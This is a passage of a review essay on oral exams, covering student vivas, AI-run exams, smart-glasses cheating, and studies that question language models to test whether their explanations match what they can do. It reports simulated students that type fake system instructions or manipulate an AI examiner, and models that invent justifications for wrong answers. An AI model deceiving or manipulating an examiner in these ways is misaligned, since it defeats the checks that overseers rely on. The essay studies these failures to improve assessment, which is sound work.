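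Unreliable marks also limit how high such correlations can be. If a viva and a written exam had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80 and measured exactly the same ability, their marks would correlate at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.75 × 0.80. A correlation of 0.52 therefore suggests considerable overlap, though the viva may also measure something else.

The two reviews interpret correlations with written tests differently. Abuzied and Nabag take a positive correlation as evidence that vivas are valid. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues, who found correlations from 0.10 to 0.74, take modest ones as evidence that vivas assess distinct skills such as clinical reasoning. If both high and low correlations support a viva's validity, no correlation could count against it. A low correlation could also come from inconsistent marking or from testing an unintended skill, such as speaking confidently.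 Comparing marks with later performance is more informative, and some studies in the larger review found that oral marks did not predict who would pass board certification.

Whether confidence should earn marks depends on the job. Abuzied and Nabag list self-confidence among the things a viva can usefully assess, and a doctor may need it to reassure patients, but an engineer doesn't need it to restore a server. The halo effect also helps confident candidates, because an examiner may credit a fluent answer with reasoning it didn't contain. Benini and colleagues note the opposite risk, that students who are anxious or working in a second language may understand more than they can say.

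Examiners also differ in how well they question. Staudenmann and colleagues cite a study of the general practitioners' oral in which few examiners asked candidates to justify their views. A candidate can pass such an exam by listing sensible options without showing that she could choose between them. Awarding marks for reasons would encourage examiners to ask for them. However, a fully scripted viva would lose the unforeseen questions that make it hard to fake. A reasonable compromise is to set the cases and criteria in advance and leave the follow-up questions open.

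### Students who could not explain their own programs

A student who can't explain her own work may have bought it, or may have done it without fully understanding it. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) asked adults on a Finnish online programming course short written questions in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The students answered just after submitting a program for automatic testing.

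In one exercise, students wrote a program to print countdowns for three rocket launches, using one loop inside another. Of the 65 students whose programs passed every test, 15 could not correctly say what their inner loop did. A common mistake was to say that it printed "Lift off!", which should appear after the countdown. In an easier exercise, 70 of the 71 students with working programs could name the two inputs to their function, but 16 could not explain the difference between returning a value and printing it. Students can name an input after a glance at the code, so an examiner who asked nothing harder would have learned little.

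These failures may overstate the students' confusion, since any answer earned full points and some students probably made little effort. Nobody checked who had written the programs, so some of the 15 may have copied theirs. But copying is not the only possible explanation, since Lehtinen and colleagues cite an earlier study of two students who wrote original, working programs while holding a fundamental misconception.

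A failed viva is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 students bought their programs, that 90% of the buyers fail a question about the code, and that 23% of the honest students also fail it, as 15 of 65 did in Finland. Then 45 buyers and about 219 honest students fail, so only 17% of those who fail are buyers. More questions would help, and Benini and colleagues advise examiners to act only on large, systematic discrepancies.

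The same answers were better evidence of ability. Lehtinen and colleagues found that correct explanations correlated more strongly with later success on the course than a working program alone did. An examiner who already knows who did the work can therefore learn something by asking about it. But the 15 students' programs worked, so an examiner who marked only the explanations would have underrated what they could do.

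### Vivas run by AI

Oral exams are expensive, which is one reason universities use them sparingly. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, automated the final exam of a product management course at New York University. In class, many students who had submitted good project analyses could not explain a single decision in them.

The exam has three parts, each with its own AI agent. The first checks the student's identity, the second asks about her project, and the third discusses a business case from the course. Three models from different companies (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) then mark the transcript out of 20 on five criteria, quoting evidence for each mark. Each model reads the others' assessments and may revise its own, and another model call decides the final mark. A person reviews the exam if the three models' marks still differ by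 more than a set amount, as happened with one of the 37 students in the second cohort.

| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| All three models gave the same mark on a criterion, before → after reading each other's | 29% → 74% | 49% → 86% |
| Agreement corrected for chance, before → after | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.90 |
| Examiner's questioning turns that contained several questions | 31% | 11% |
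| Surveyed students who felt it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Surveyed students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

Grading cost $0.29 per exam in the first cohort and about $0.96 in the second. A $99 monthly subscription covered speech. At full price for speech, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, compared with $25 for two human graders each paid $25 an hour. Writing a new exam took four to eight hours.

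The high agreement after discussion is not independent agreement, because the models had by then been given each other's marks. Only the earlier figures measure independent agreement, and both are below the usual threshold of 0.80. Ipeirotis and Rizakos judged from the models' written arguments that the marks had changed because of evidence and not just through convergence, but they could not rule out convergence. All three models also marked the same conversation, and nobody sat the exam twice with different cases, so its reliability across cases, the weak point of the general practitioners' oral, is unknown.

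There is only informal evidence that the marks were right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first cohort, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. He accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence for them, but he knew the models' marks when he did so. Marks for designing experiments rose from 1.94 to 2.70 out of 4 after the course gave the topic more time. Such a rise is expected if the marks measure learning, though other changes to the exam may have contributed.

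Long answers did not seem to earn extra marks. The shortest exam in the first cohort lasted nine minutes and got the highest mark, 19 out of 20, while the longest lasted 41 minutes and got 12. Ipeirotis and Rizakos still warn that the format favors people who can put their thoughts into words quickly. One international student knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure.

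In the first cohort, the AI examiner asked up to four questions at once, and when students asked it to repeat a question, it often changed the wording and sometimes the meaning. It also interrupted students after five seconds of silence to ask whether they were still there. Raising the limit to 15 seconds did not stop the interruptions, so the next version will wait 30. The examiner's voice was cloned from a professor's conference speech, and students found it aggressive. The complaints stopped after a calmer voice replaced it.

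The most serious security fault was in how the examiner chose cases. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had told it to pick one of eight at random, but it chose the same case in six of the first seven exams. When they removed that case, it chose one other case in 14 of the next 22. Students could have told each other what to prepare. The guarantee that Goldwasser and colleagues proved for interactive proofs depends on the verifier making unbiased random choices, and this examiner's choices were badly biased. For the second cohort, ordinary code chose the cases, and none came up in more than 22% of exams.

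Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built a simpler typed viva that estimates whether a student wrote an essay. They tried it on an essay Drake had written in 2012, and it reported 95% confidence that he was the author. They did not try it on an impostor, so the result does not show how often it would catch one. They also warn that a student could paste the viva's questions into another language model, and recommend holding such exams in a supervised room.

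### Hidden help

The New York students took their exams at home and filmed themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that neither the video nor the transcript would expose a fluent student repeating answers from a hidden AI system.

Examining students in person no longer rules this out. AI glasses, which often look like ordinary glasses, can pick up an examiner's question and display an answer in the wearer's line of sight, as Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026) explains. In a controlled test in Hong Kong, answers from such glasses scored 92.5% in an undergraduate exam, among the top five in a class of more than 100, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). The students in the Australian survey who thought cheating unlikely in vivas answered years before such devices were on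 sale.

A 2026 court case in London gives some idea of how live coaching looks to a questioner. A businessman wore smart glasses while a barrister cross-examined him, and Law Gazette reports that the judge rejected his evidence after finding that someone had coached him through them. Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) quotes the judge's observation that he paused before replying, even after the interpreter had translated the question. The barrister and the interpreter then heard interference coming from him. After he took the glasses off, his phone began playing a voice aloud.

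With silent equipment, the pauses would have been the only sign of hidden help, and honest candidates also pause. The New York exam had to allow longer silences because students were using them to think. Follow-up questions still make hidden help harder to use, since the student has to get a relevant answer quickly and say it naturally, but they become less effective as the devices get faster.

Nobody knows how common such cheating is. Thomas Corbin, a researcher at Deakin, told Times Higher Education that most known cases were discovered by chance. In Taiwan, for example, inspectors noticed that an applicant's glasses frame was warm. Corbin and his colleagues acknowledged in June that wearable AI was not yet widespread or very capable, although people bought seven million pairs of one brand of smart glasses in 2025. England's exams regulator has warned about smart glasses (The News International,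 *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns*, 2026), and South Korean universities are rewriting their rules (Jung, *As AI glasses get harder to detect*, 2026).

Corbin and his colleagues use the term "enforcement illusion" for a ban that nobody can enforce, because a university that relies on one keeps claiming, without good grounds, that its exams are free of AI. Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026) also reports their concern that examiners would have to scrutinise hearing aids and religious dress. Eaton, Kumar and colleagues, in *AI smart glasses and the future of academic integrity*, object that treating smart glasses as cheating devices overlooks their value to people who need them for access.

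Supervision can confirm who took the exam and keep out visible notes and ordinary phones. It can also make hidden help riskier and harder to use. But without a reliable way to find concealed devices, a university cannot certify that the candidate answered unaided. Corbin would rather design assessments that allow the technology than keep trying to separate students from it. That suits jobs in which people will use AI, but such assessments measure the student and the AI together, and a hospital may still need to know what a doctor can do without AI.

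## Oral examinations of AI models: why follow-up questions lose force

An oral exam can expose a student who bought an essay because the student has to answer questions about someone else's work. Follow-up questions are less revealing with a language model because the same system that wrote a fluent repair plan also answers the questions about it, without getting tired or embarrassed.

An examiner has reason to doubt a student who can't say why she suspected the port, but a model will nearly always give some reason, which may have little to do with how it arrived at the plan. Language models write text a small piece at a time, each based on what came before, so an explanation that follows a conclusion can't have produced it. Models with a reasoning mode work through a problem in writing before they answer, but a later explanation may still not match that reasoning.

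The first experiments on questioning models, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now obsolete. The scores are out of date, but the experiments' designs and failures still help in planning a test.

### Questions about code

Lehtinen had asked Finnish students about their own programs and later tried the method on models. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) had GPT-3.5 write ten working solutions to each of six Python exercises. Software then generated 399 multiple-choice questions about the 60 programs and worked out the correct answers. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly and GPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

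GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 had written the programs. Such questions should favor the author in a student's oral exam, but here each model received the program's text in a new conversation, so GPT-3.5 had no memory of writing it. The questions therefore tested how well each model could read code. Like the students, GPT-4 did better on names than on behavior, identifying variable names 98% of the time but correctly tracing a variable's values only 70% of the time.

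In 14 of its 47 wrong answers, GPT-4 started a correct explanation and then invented something to justify the answer it had already given. For example, when asked for the last line of a loop that ended on line 7, it answered line 6. Its explanation placed line 7 inside the loop but still concluded that the loop ended on line 6. GPT-3.5 gave a valid explanation alongside 17 of its 122 wrong answers, so an examiner who marked only the explanations would have passed those 17.

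### Adaptive interviews

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, had GPT-4 interview other models for up to five rounds, starting from a benchmark question and basing each new question on the conversation so far. GPT-4 also marked the replies for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. To see what memorised answers would earn, Yu and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Llama 2 7B, on the answers to a science benchmark:

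| Training | Benchmark score | Interview score | Interview accuracy | Interview conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 70.6 |
| Answers added during fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 57.7 |
| Answers added during pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 49.0 |

Memorised answers raised the benchmark score but did not help in the interview, where the altered models scored well below the ordinary one. Memorising some answers would not by itself cause that drop. The altered models tended to wander off topic and repeat themselves, and they lost more marks for conciseness than for accuracy, so the interview partly measured damage to their ability to converse. A model that had memorised the answers and still conversed well might have scored as highly as the ordinary one.

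The interview marks correlated at 0.81 with those of human experts, who judged single replies and may also have rewarded fluency. Yu and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4 could answer itself. They acknowledge that the method assumes an examiner more capable than the candidate, but no such examiner exists for the strongest model.

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o altered the benchmark questions before the interview started. Two small models trained on the answers to a mathematics test averaged 69% and 42% on the original questions but only 12% and 11% on the altered ones, not far above versions without that training. Changing the questions therefore removed most of the gain from training on the answers before the interviewer asked any follow-up questions.

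The follow-ups themselves varied greatly in value. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as a candidate, handled them well:

| Type of question | After a right first answer | After a wrong first answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99% | 17% | 5.8 |
| Science and technology facts | 93% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Mixed reasoning | 96% | 82% | 1.2 |

A good reply to a follow-up was useful evidence that the first answer was right in mathematics, but it was almost no use in mixed reasoning, where GPT-4o answered follow-ups about its wrong answers nearly as well as those about its right ones. The mathematics figure may also be too high, because the interviewer marked both the first answer and the follow-up reply, and its judgment of the first could have affected its mark for the second.

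The interviewer also gave hints after wrong answers. GPT-3.5's score in mathematics rose from 8% to 35% after two rounds of hints, although Kim and colleagues had told the interviewer not to reveal the answer. Some of that improvement came from the examiner. A later system, *JudgeAgent* (2025), makes its questions harder or easier as it updates its estimate of the model's ability. This helps find the level at which a model starts to fail, but harder questions expose bluffing only if they are also harder to answer with a plausible bluff.

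### Cross-examination by another model

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed a method from the courtroom. One model makes a factual claim, and another questions it, looks for contradictions and decides whether the claim is true, without consulting any outside source. The two can be copies of the same model. With GPT-3 in both roles, the averages across four sets of factual questions were as follows:

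| Method | False claims caught | Rejected claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 20% | 76% |
| Cross-examination without follow-ups | 68% | 73% |
| One cross-examination with follow-ups | 68% | 77% |
| Majority of three with follow-ups | 75% | 81% |

Specific questions worked much better than asking the model whether it was sure. Cohen and colleagues credited follow-ups with raising the share of false claims caught from 68% to 75%. However, their three examinations differed only in the follow-up questions, so without them the three were probably equivalent to a single examination. A single examination with follow-ups caught no more false claims than the version without them, though its rejections were slightly more accurate. Most of the benefit came from the opening questions, which the examiner wrote before receiving any answers.

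Cross-examination failed mainly when a model's false beliefs supported one another. In one examination, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (corners). When asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each, but the model's answers were consistent because they correctly described a cube.

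### Simulated students who bluff

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) tried an AI examiner at the University of Illinois on simulated students, some of them designed to cheat. The examiner consists of two agents. An interviewer holds a typed conversation with the student but cannot see the answers. A hidden evaluator has the marking scheme, tracks the student's progress and tells the interviewer what to pursue next.

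Ignorance was difficult to simulate because a language model playing a student who knew nothing about the Turing test could reveal real knowledge of it. Challen and Zilles therefore invented a topic, the "Korvath Procedure" for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, and gave each simulated student only the facts it was meant to know. This gives a clean baseline for an uninformed student, because the model has no prior knowledge of the topic to draw on.

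Six of the 11 simulated students used dishonest or evasive tactics. One confidently made things up, and another tried to extract answers from the interviewer and repeat them. The others gave minimal replies, changed the subject, typed fake system instructions or tried to manipulate the examiner psychologically. All six got the lowest grade. But Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it graded the simulated students correctly, so the result confirms that the revisions worked but doesn't independently estimate the error rate. Even if all six tactics had failed in new cases, the true rate at which such tactics succeed could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

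The marking scheme gave a student full credit for volunteering an idea after at most a general prompt, such as "can you say more?", and partial credit if a specific question was needed. Repeating what the interviewer had supplied earned no credit.

The examiner applied this rule poorly to real students. It gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts in a small class, while a different model that later read the full transcripts gave it to only two. The original model also graded more strictly when it reread whole transcripts, which suggests that grading during the conversation had made it lenient. The right grades are uncertain because Challen and Zilles agreed on only six of the ten attempts they both marked.

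To reproduce the fault, the researchers added a simulated student who knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. The student deserved at most the second-highest grade but received the highest. While trying to draw out more detail, the evaluator had included terms from the reference answers in its guidance to the interviewer. A second reading of the full transcript lowered the grade by two levels. Examiners of AI models also need this second reading, since a fluent model may be able to build a whole answer around one technical term in the question.

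The six cheats failed because they knew nothing about the topic. But a model that cannot repair servers has usually read a lot about server repair, and no simulated student knew the topic fully but was unable to do the work. A marking scheme can also reward fluency directly. In a small technical test in *CALLIOPE* (Kadir, 2026), an AI examiner scored a spoken answer full of misconceptions at zero for content but 0.60 out of 1 for clarity. The answer's total was only 8 out of 100 because clarity carried little weight.

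### Questions that are harder to talk around

Four kinds of question depend less on how well the candidate talks. Suppose a model has written a program like one in the study by Lehtinen and colleagues, and has explained it well. The program averages the positive numbers in a list.

The tester can ask for a computed answer, such as what the program returns for the list 4, −2, 8, 0. Running it gives (4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) uses questions like this and tells the model to reply with only the value, so there is no prose to grade. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the model instead judges whether a proposed output is correct. The wrong outputs come from running the same program on other inputs, so they look plausible, but a guess is right half the time. The tester should also count only the first attempt. The method in *Are Large Language Models Robust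 in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) lets models revise wrong predictions several times, which would guarantee success on a yes-or-no question.

The tester changes the condition "greater than zero" to "zero or greater". The result must now be (4 + 8 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4, so a model that repeats 6 is wrong. Renaming a variable in the original program should leave the answer at 6. Including both kinds of change catches a model that alters its answer whenever the question looks different.

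A tester can check a model's later answers against a commitment it made earlier. For example, the tester asks whether adding a zero to the list can ever change the original program's result, and the model correctly says no. Several questions later, the tester asks for the result with a second zero in the list. Any answer other than 6 contradicts what the model has already said. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports contradictions of this general kind, such as different dates for the same event.

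The tester asks for the original result in 20 new conversations that don't include the model's earlier answers. If the model gives the answer 6 in 15 of them and 4 in the other five, it is less reliable than it might have seemed from a single conversation.

Now suppose the model wrongly believes that the original program counts zeros. It predicts 4 for the first list and says that adding a second zero would lower the result to 3, which follows from its false belief. It gives the same answers in all 20 sessions. The commitment and the repeated sessions don't expose the error, because the answers all agree with each other. Running the program does expose it, and so does the changed condition, because the model answers 4 both before and after a change that should have altered the result.

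A tester could question a model about the failing server in the same way, by asking which requests will succeed after the port is changed and then sending those requests to a copy of the system with that change. Correct predictions would be evidence of understanding, though not of skill at repair.

### Consistent errors

Consistency is some evidence that a model's answer is right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, placed irrelevant sentences before questions, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem. They compared 30 answers with the added sentences and 30 without. Across 16 models, a right answer was more stable than a wrong one 92% of the time in arithmetic and 82% of the time on short factual questions, where guessing would give 50%. On high-school statistics the figure was only 60%, and the models repeated the same wrong answers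 to many of the questions. The models' stated confidence was little better than guessing, at 49–54% across all six benchmarks.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched from 38% to 51%. The chance of a match rose in all ten of the study's comparisons. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were harder to find by asking again.

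A model's consistency can be weak evidence that its answers are correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most on a hard science benchmark, yet its agreement had the weakest correlation with correctness, at 0.20. Althoubi reports that its majority answer was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, although that estimate comes from runs by students who did not record the exact model version. Using a second model doesn't fully solve the problem. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that confident errors recur across models from different companies.

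*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical benchmarks. This correlation across models does not show that consistency causes the mistakes.

Consistent answers may also become weaker evidence of competence. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to be consistent across related questions and with their own descriptions of how they behave. If developers do this, contradictions may become rarer even where the answers are wrong. A contradiction would still show that at least one of the model's answers was wrong.

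## Paired tests: explaining a concept and then using it

A model can answer an examiner's questions correctly and consistently and still fail to do what it describes. A paired test checks for this directly. The same model first states a concept, rule or plan and then has to use it, and the tester counts how often the use fails after a correct statement:

conditional failure rate = correct statements followed by a wrong use ÷ all correct statements

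Suppose two models each explain 100 server faults and then try to repair them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation right, repair works | 57 | 57 |
| Explanation right, repair fails | 38 | 3 |
| Explanation wrong, repair works | 3 | 3 |
| Explanation wrong, repair fails | 2 | 37 |
| Conditional failure rate | 38 ÷ 95 = 40% | 3 ÷ 60 = 5% |

Both models repair 60 faults, but someone who graded only the explanations would rank A far ahead, by 95 to 60. A's repairs fail 40% of the time whether its explanation is right or wrong, so its explanations don't help predict which repairs will work. B's explanations do, because its repairs fail after 5% of right explanations and 93% of wrong ones. The failure rate after right statements therefore means little without the rate after wrong ones. In Clark and colleagues' counts for Claude Code, the failure rate was 16% after right statements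 and 46% after wrong ones.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has 8 syllables instead of 7 will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one question can expose it.

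In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions for which:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

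A person who gets the whole keystone set right must therefore understand the concept. But this holds only for interpretations in *F*ₕ. If models can have other interpretations, a model might answer every question in *S* correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, whose facades gave an illusion of substance.

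Suppose the only mistake people make about haikus is about the middle line. Asking for the definition would then be a complete test for people. But a model could define a haiku correctly and still accept any three-line poem about nature as one, and the test would not detect that error.

The reasoning is valid, but it does not establish that any particular exam contains a keystone set, even for people. Students memorise definitions they cannot use. If a definition is not a keystone for people, a model that gives the definition and then fails to apply it may be making the same mistake people make. The argument still gives testers good reason to validate an exam on models, even if the exam works well on people.

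### The experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers marked 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In generation, they wrote a new instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that contains the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example so that it became or stopped being an instance, such as by completing a haiku with a missing section.

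In one failure, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but did not produce a rhyme when asked to use it. It then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

The published rates need some care, because the study doubled those for yes-or-no questions so that 1 would correspond to guessing:

| Test | Published rate | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
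| Classification after a correct definition | 0.55 | about 28% (guessing: 50%) |
| Generation after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
| Incoherence (explained below) | 0.22 | 11% (guessing: 50%) |

The doubling is defensible because it adjusts for correct guesses. But readers could easily take 0.55 to mean, mistakenly, that models misclassified more than half of the examples.

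The lack of a human comparison is a more serious weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they thought people who understood the concepts would not make, but did not give the tasks to people. The study also cannot show how strongly a correct definition indicates that a model can use the concept, because only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to estimate how often models fail to use a concept after defining it incorrectly.

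Some failures may also have had little to do with the concept. Averaged across the models, they failed at generation about 71% of the time in game theory, 40% in literature and 16% for psychological biases. The game theory tasks added numerical demands, such as a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers, or a game in which a player's best strategy uses an action with a stated probability. A model could understand the concept and still get the arithmetic wrong. For biases, classification was harder than generation, with about 35% of answers wrong. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

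Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether their entry test was too easy by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with knowing a concept. This improved later performance only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

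The incoherence measure instead tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it needs no answer key. Each of nine models wrote true and false instances of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one was a true instance. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its instances, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so on about 2%.

Models that contradicted themselves less did not always use the concept better. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode, but failed at editing 52% of the time, compared with 36% for V3. A model with a low incoherence score may therefore still misunderstand a concept consistently, just as repeated questioning can miss a false belief that a model holds consistently.

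### The same design on newer models

The models in that study are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted that design to puzzles and tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the original puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* added five tests of the same rule. The model had to write a program that carries it out, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Software checked every answer, so the models got no credit for fluent prose.

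The models solved 63–89% of the original puzzles but passed all five added tests on only 21–58% of them, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points per model. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues report this kind of baseline for comparison. They also found that models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written a correct program for it, which the need to pass all five tests does not explain.

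Inconsistent puzzle-solving could explain it, though. Each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have reached a different one. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort. On 50 new puzzles, all five models did far worse, passing all the tests on 1–8% of the puzzles. Team members had confirmed that a person could solve each new puzzle in its original form, but they did not try the five added tests on people.

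To tell whether a model failed to recall a rule or failed to use it, a tester can include the correct rule in the prompt. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried something similar with stories about what people know. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will complain to the shop instead of buying it.

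On one set of such stories, a small 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B, identified what the character knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. To score that far below chance, the model must have been making a systematic error, perhaps by treating the character as if she knew everything in the story.

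A reminder about the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%. Much of the original failure could therefore be corrected without further training, although 63.2% is still not far above guessing. Giving the model an answered question from a related story raised the score to 66.0% but cut accuracy at judging the character's behavior from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues caution against taking a successful reminder as proof that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, or continued failure as proof of an inherent limit.

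### Games and tools

The knowing-doing gap mentioned at the start also appears in games. In an early example, *BALROG* (2024), a collection of game tests by Paglieri and colleagues, tested models on questions about NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, and then had them play it. The questions covered dangers such as eating rotten food, which can kill the player, and climbing the stairs on the first level, which ends the game. Agents often did both when playing. The researchers recorded no result when a danger never came up, so the comparison depends on which situations each agent reached.

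*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model explained an algorithm and used it in the same conversation. Gemma 2 27B had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It first wrote out a standard algorithm, which scores each option by its average payoff plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. It then computed the scores and chose an option. The researchers checked the computed scores against the true ones and, separately, whether the model chose the best option or only the best of those it had already tried. The model had just written the scores down, so it did not have to remember them.

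In *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick wrote that its character should go through a door to leave a room. It had earlier correctly described the door as below and to the left, but it kept pressing "down" and stayed stuck on the same screen.

The most detailed figures come from *From Knowing to Acting*, a June 2026 study of tool use in which Li, Yue and colleagues gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it start the task, and separately let it attempt the task and recorded which tools it used. Some tasks, such as looking up live data, required tools throughout, some required none, and others mixed steps of both kinds.

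Their measure of the gap is the percentage of tasks on which a model chose the right tools in advance but used the wrong ones, minus the percentage on which the reverse happened. On tasks that required tools throughout, it fell from 42.58 points for Qwen3-235B without reasoning to 1.96 with it. Their published shares also yield conditional failure rates:

| Model | Tools needed throughout | Tools needed for some steps | No tools needed |
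|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 45% | 93% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 4% | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 90% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 81% | 67% |

The two Qwen figures for mixed tasks are uncertain because those models named the right tools in advance on only 4–6% of those tasks. The difference between percentages can also mislead here. Without reasoning, Qwen's gap on mixed tasks was only −4 points, even though it was wrong both in advance and in practice on 88% of them.

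A model counted as acting wrongly if it used a tool it didn't need, such as a translator for a sentence it could translate itself, so the large figures in the last two columns do not mean that the models failed the tasks. GPT-5.5 still completed 85% of the mixed tasks and 87% of those that needed no tools. The gap mattered more where tools were essential. Qwen completed 64% of those tasks without reasoning and 98% with it.

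Whether a tool is necessary also depends on the model, since a strong model can do sums that a weak one needs a calculator for. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines necessity by each model's own performance. Across four models, tool use did not match need on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of factual ones. These mismatches include cases where the model did not recognise the need and cases where it did but failed to act on it.

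### Longer tasks

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, tested 15 models as agents serving simulated bank customers. They predicted each model's score from its results on ordinary benchmarks, using a formula fitted to other companies' models. On a 100-point scale, Claude Fable 5 scored 8 points higher than predicted and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points lower. When the researchers split the tasks into separate groups, the models' gaps between actual and predicted scores ranked in much the same order in each. This matters to a buyer, because a gap that varied randomly between groups would be little use. The gaps in recovering from errors were less stable.

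Stable gaps do not prove that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to use abilities it had. The predictions for both groups of tasks came from the same benchmark scores, so a benchmark that overrated Gemini would produce the same shortfall in each. The predictions were also imprecise, with a squared error only about 37% lower than that of predicting an average score for every model.

*How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling. Each problem requires a report that defines the question, builds a model, solves it with code and checks the results. On a ten-point scale, the AI models came close to experts at understanding the problem but typically scored only 2–3 for writing code and validating results. Larger models in the Qwen family were better at understanding the problems but not consistently better at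 carrying out the solutions.

A general marking scheme hid this pattern. It gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5, and its agreement with experts was 0.012, where 1 is perfect. A scheme with specific criteria for each stage of each problem reached 0.673. The falling scores are averages for each stage, and the later stages may be harder, so the scores are not a conditional failure rate.

### Four explanations

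A wrong action after a correct statement can have several causes, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | What a tester should find if it is right |
|---|---|
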